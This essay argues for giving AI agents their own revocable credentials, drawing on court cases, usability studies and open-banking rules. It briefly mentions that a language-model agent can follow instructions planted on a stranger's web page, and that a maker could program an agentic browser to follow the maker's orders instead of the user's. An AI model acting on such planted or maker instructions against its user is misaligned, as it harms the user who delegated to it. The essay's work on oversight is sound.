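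Browser agents are the hardest case for South because they click through pages as a person would, bypassing every control built into programming interfaces. The main possible solution in the white paper is Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard under which an agent cryptographically signs each web request. Cloudflare and Vercel are among the companies working on it.

Web Bot Auth would help Ruth's shop more than it would help Ruth. The signature identifies the company that runs the agent, so the shop could refuse all of that company's agents at once. But it doesn't record Ruth's approval or give her anything to revoke, so she would still have to end the agent's session herself.

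South presents no evidence that people put off stopping agents, but the accountability argument doesn't need any. WorkOS, which sells login software for agents, paid for some of South's time on the white paper. The company would benefit if services adopted the argument's conclusion, though that is no reason to reject the argument.

### Do people hesitate?

Nobody seems to have tested the second premise directly. Researchers could give two groups of people the same agent, running on its own tokens in one group and in the user's session in the other. They would tell each group what stopping the agent involved, have the agent start behaving oddly, and measure how long people waited to stop it.

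The nearest evidence concerns passwords. *(How) Do People Change Their Passwords After a Breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2020) used records from volunteers' home computers. Of 63 people with accounts at sites that had announced a breach, a third changed their passwords there, and only 13% did so within three months. The study doesn't show that inconvenience was why people delayed or didn't change them, because some may not have heard about the breach or cared about the account.

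Yue's case supports the opposite conclusion. She ran to her computer and killed every process on it, and the disruption to her other programs hardly mattered because hundreds of emails were at stake.

A simple model shows when the cost of stopping ought to matter. Let p be the probability that the agent is doing harm, D the harm that stopping it would prevent, and v the value of the work lost if the agent was in fact behaving well. Let k be the cost to the user of restoring her own access. Stopping the agent is worthwhile if

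pD > k + (1 − p)v, or equivalently p > (k + v) / (D + v)

Suppose Ruth would spend 60 minutes apologizing if the agent sent more strange messages, would lose 5 minutes of work by stopping a harmless agent, and would need 25 minutes to change her password on every device. If the agent knows her password, stopping it is worthwhile if she thinks there is at least a 46% chance that something is wrong (30/65). If the agent has its own tokens, she doesn't have to change her password, and the threshold falls to about 8% (5/65).

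| Harm that stopping would prevent | Threshold if the agent knows her password | Threshold if the agent has its own tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 46% | 8% |
| 10 hours | 5% | Under 1% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern holds more generally. When the possible harm is great, Ruth should act on a slight suspicion whether the agent uses her credentials or its own. Separate credentials change her decision most when the harm is moderate and the signs are ambiguous, as with the first odd message. The model also depends on her knowing what she would lose by stopping the agent. If she wrongly believes that removing it will log her out of her mail, she may hesitate even though she would lose nothing.

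### Finding the right switch

The third premise is true of the credentials themselves, because revoking an agent's token doesn't affect the user's password or cookies. But people can revoke a token only if they remember that the app has access and can find it in a list.

In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied how well people know which apps they have connected to their accounts. They first asked 432 Google users to recall the apps they had approved. Then 214 of those users took a second survey and installed a browser extension that, according to the study's *Artifact Appendix*, read the entries on their connected-apps pages.

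In the first group, 52% remembered approving at least one app with access to their account data, while 67% of the second group had such an app. The groups weren't identical, so the difference is only a rough measure of forgetting. Participants also worried more about apps seeing their email address than reading their mail or calendar, perhaps because they assumed that Google had vetted the apps. Balash and colleagues suggested that Google show when each app last used its access and automatically revoke access for apps that people no longer use.

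Lists of logged-in devices are harder to use. Daffalla, Bohuk and colleagues (2023), in *Account Security Interfaces*, analyzed 28 consultations at a clinic for survivors of partner abuse, in which advisers and survivors tried to work out who had access to an account. The lists were important but often confusing. The researchers then tested four major services and found that an intruder could hide a login or disguise its details on all four.

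Both studies predate today's agents. An agent that answers Ruth's mail every day is harder to forget than a quiz app she approved years ago, and there is no particular reason to expect a malfunctioning agent to disguise its login. Still, the findings favor tokens over a separate browser session, because a connected-apps page usually shows the agent under a product name, while a device list may show only a browser and a city.

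The third premise therefore needs a qualification. Separate credentials let a user stop an agent without locking herself out, but she also has to recognize the right entry and know that removing it won't affect her own login.

### Sites that won't cooperate

Many sites have no way to issue an agent a token. Browser agents are appealing because they work on these sites anyway, using the same buttons and forms as a person, which is how Ruth's agent reordered her coffee. Educated Guesswork notes that proposals to give agents their own identity work less well when the site doesn't cooperate, and that an agent has to act as the user to buy things for her.

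This is a good objection to requiring OAuth everywhere, but a weaker one to giving agents their own credentials. The agent can log in through its own browser or send its requests through an intermediary, and Ruth can then revoke its access without losing hers. Neither arrangement requires the shop to add anything.

The agent would still have all the user's rights at the shop, but some researchers are trying to add limits on her side. Zhou and Zhang's survey of access control for agents describes ceLLMate, which intercepts the requests an agent's browser sends and checks them against a policy. Someone still has to work out, for each site, which requests change an address and which order coffee.

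Requiring delegated access everywhere would therefore rule out a lot of useful work, much more than requiring a separate session wherever the site allows one.

### Broad permissions and endless requests

Even where a service offers delegated access, users may have little control over what an agent does with it. Zhou and Zhang find that current standards for connecting agents provide only coarse scopes.

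Narrower permissions mean that users have to approve more requests. South expects that one person could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, and that people faced with so many prompts will start approving them by reflex. A token approved without reading may be as powerful as a password. This already happens with ordinary apps, as when a Vercel employee granted Context "Allow All" permissions.

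The objection is right that coarse scopes make separate credentials less useful for limiting harm in advance, but coarse scopes don't make an agent harder to stop. Ruth can revoke a token with every permission as easily as one with a single permission, and she keeps her own login either way. If she shared her password instead, she would have neither narrow limits nor an easy way to stop the agent.

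Several designs try to reduce the number of requests:

| Design | What the user decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A general policy | Limits such as a budget or a maximum number of calls | The policy doesn't foresee a harmful action |
| Approval of a goal | A request such as "Book my travel for the conference" | Software translates the goal into the wrong permissions |
| Approval by risk | Only actions that look unusual or dangerous | The software misjudges the risk |
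| Learned preferences | Occasional choices, from which software predicts the rest | The prediction is wrong |

South describes the first three, and Zhou and Zhang cover research on the fourth. They also describe Janus, which applies the user's standing rules first and passes only the requests those rules don't settle to an assistant that can consult the user.

Approval by risk could use an existing standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent sends the authorization server a request to do something unusual, and the server sends Ruth an approval request on her phone. The agent can continue its other work while it waits. When she answers, the server sends her answer to the agent or holds it until the agent requests it. The approval request can include a short message describing the action, which helps if she gave the agent the task several hours earlier.

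These designs all require Ruth to trust other software to decide when to involve her. Zhou and Zhang point out that a rule is only as good as its translation into something a computer can check. A mistake in that translation could allow an action that Ruth would have refused, so she would still need a quick way to revoke the agent's access afterwards.

### Who else can use the switch

A separate credential that lets Ruth cut off an agent may also let the service cut off an agent she wants to keep. This is the most serious practical objection, and the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows why.

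Writing for the appeals court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) recounts that Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's agents could not use Amazon's store. Amazon could have used a label identifying the assistant as an agent to block it, so Perplexity had a strong reason to let it pass as the customer.

Both companies describe control over the agent as a way to protect someone. In its letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) wrote that hiding the agent interfered with its efforts to manage security risks to customers. It argued in its request for a rehearing that website owners are the "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026). Perplexity answered that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). On that view, the customer chooses the software and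 decides when to stop using it.

Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. Educated Guesswork points out that many search results on Amazon are paid placements, which an agent can ignore. Amazon sells its own agent products too. Its security concerns may still be valid, but a company with these incentives might block a harmless agent that its customer likes.

The court sided with Perplexity on anti-hacking law in August. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left that ruling in place on September 10. But the ruling is narrow and doesn't give customers a right to keep an agent connected. In a footnote, Smith wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

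Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant Muse on September 20, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent violated the terms they had accepted. Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law.

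Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, yet Amazon blocked it. An agent that poses as its user can therefore still lose its access, so not identifying itself protects the user's choice of software less than Perplexity's position suggests.

If Ruth's agent logs in through its own browser, it has a separate credential and she can end its session, but the shop may see that session as Ruth using a second computer. A credential registered in the agent's name gives the shop a reliable way to single out the agent.

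| Agent's access | Can Ruth end it alone? | Can the service end it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| It works in her session | Only by removing the agent from her browser | Only if it recognizes the agent's behavior |
| It has its own unlabelled session | Yes, if she can find the session | Only if it recognizes the agent's behavior or location |
| It has a token in its own name | Yes | Yes |

An unlabelled session may break the shop's terms, and the shop may respond by suspending the customer. If the agent has its own named token, a shop that is determined to act can revoke the token instead of suspending Ruth's whole account, so she could lose the agent and keep her order history.

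The agent's maker can also stop the agent. Amazon's lawyer told the appeals court that the shopping stops if someone severs the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer, because the model runs on Perplexity's servers. Educated Guesswork replies that this is only an implementation detail, since Perplexity could ship a less powerful model that runs on the user's computer. The detail matters for revocation because a maker that hosts the model can stop a faulty agent for every user within minutes, but can also cut off users who depend on the agent. With a local model, only the user and the service could stop the agent.

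South acknowledges that named credentials could also harm privacy, because an agent identity precise enough for an audit would let companies follow the same agent from site to site and build a profile of its user. Cryptographic methods could let an agent prove that it has permission without revealing which agent it is, but South considers fitting them into existing standards a significant challenge. A simpler precaution is to give the agent a different identifier at each service, which would still let Ruth revoke its access at each one.

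### A person's software as the person

The last objection is that software acting for a user doesn't need its own credentials. In web terminology, a browser is a "user agent". It fetches pages, fills in addresses and blocks advertisements on the user's instructions, and nobody expects it to have a separate account. In court, Perplexity likened its assistant to the Safari browser filling in a customer's payment details, and argued that the assistant has no intent apart from what the user directs it to do.

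Educated Guesswork extends the point beyond shopping. If a site can use its terms to dictate which software its visitors run, it could also forbid ad blockers and sue the makers of browsers that include one. Someone who struggles with a page's colors or layout can now change them without asking permission. South also expects that identifying agents could lead to a two-tiered web, in which recognized agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. A small developer's agent, or one that Ruth wrote herself, might face those restrictions.

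These are strong reasons to stop sites from deciding what software people may use, but they don't show that the agent should share Ruth's cookie. An executive's assistant may have authority to do everything the executive does at the office, but he still carries his own building pass, so the executive can cancel it without replacing her own. Likewise, Ruth could give her agent all her rights at the shop through a session of its own.

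The comparison with Safari also fails once the agent misbehaves. Autofill enters the address Ruth saved, but a language model chooses its own steps and can follow instructions from a stranger's web page. Educated Guesswork itself warns that traffic from a user's computer doesn't always reflect what she directed, because the maker of an agentic browser could program it to follow the maker's orders. The more an agent can depart from what its user wants, the more she needs to be able to tell its access from hers.

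The objection still limits the conclusion to separate credentials that the user controls. It is also a reason not to require her to get every site's approval for her choice of agent.

### What happened with bank passwords

Banks went through a similar change. Budgeting apps used to ask customers for their online-banking passwords, log in as them and copy the balances and transactions from the page, a practice called screen scraping. The bank could mistake these logins for the customer's own. Like Ruth with her mail password, a customer couldn't cut off one app's access without disconnecting the others.

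Under the newer arrangement, often called open banking, the customer tells her bank which accounts to share, and each app gets its own token, which she can revoke separately.

Since January 2018, the EU's second Payment Services Directive has required a bank to let a licensed app access a customer's payment accounts with her explicit consent, even if the app has no contract with the bank. The app must identify itself, and in exchange the bank can refuse it access only for objectively justified and documented reasons related to unauthorized or fraudulent access. The bank must normally tell the customer why, and must restore access when those reasons no longer apply.

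This deals with the objection that Perplexity's position raises, because an app can safely identify itself to a bank if the law prevents the bank from using the app's name to shut out a competitor. Amazon has no comparable duty towards shopping agents.

The EU, the UK and the US have set different rules for ending an app's access:

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the customer ends access | Through the app; a new regulation adds a dashboard at the bank | Through the app, or through the bank's own dashboard under the UK standard | Through the app, by a method as easy as signing up; the bank may offer one too |
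| Routine check | A new login at the bank, generally every 180 days | The app asks her to confirm every 90 days | A new authorization every year |
| Grounds for a bank to refuse an app | Evidence of unauthorized or fraudulent access | Much the same as in the EU | A specific risk, which the bank must treat consistently |
| Legal position | The 2018 rules apply; negotiators provisionally agreed on the new regulation in November 2025 | In force | A final rule from 2024, which a court stopped the regulator from enforcing in October 2025 |

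The US rule, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, would prohibit banks from letting apps use a customer's own login details to access the new interfaces. It would also require an app to stop collecting data once the customer revokes its access. The Bureau began reconsidering the rule in 2025, and a federal court in Kentucky barred the Bureau from enforcing it in the meantime.

American banks and apps had already begun moving to tokens, though no law required it, and this left the banks with more control over the terms. In 2025, JPMorgan Chase told the companies that connect apps to banks that it would charge them for access, and it later reached an agreement with Plaid, one of the largest. A customer who can easily revoke an app's token can still lose an app she likes if its maker can't afford the connection.

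Many people now use these connections. The UK had about 15 million open-banking users by mid-2025, and the Financial Data Exchange, which maintains the main North American standard, counted about 114 million customer connections that year. These totals don't measure how many people still share a bank password, or whether customers drop unwanted apps sooner now that doing so is easier. Evidence that customers drop them sooner would have helped support the second premise.

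The precedent shows that an industry can replace shared passwords with revocable tokens, and that regulators can limit a service's power to misuse them. But regulators already supervised banks closely, and the EU and UK license the apps that connect to them. Online shops are far more numerous, and few have a regulator that could order them to build an interface for agents. Budgeting apps also mostly read data, while Ruth's agent sends messages and spends money. A shop that had to admit such agents would want to know who pays when one orders the wrong thing, which rules about revocation don't cover.
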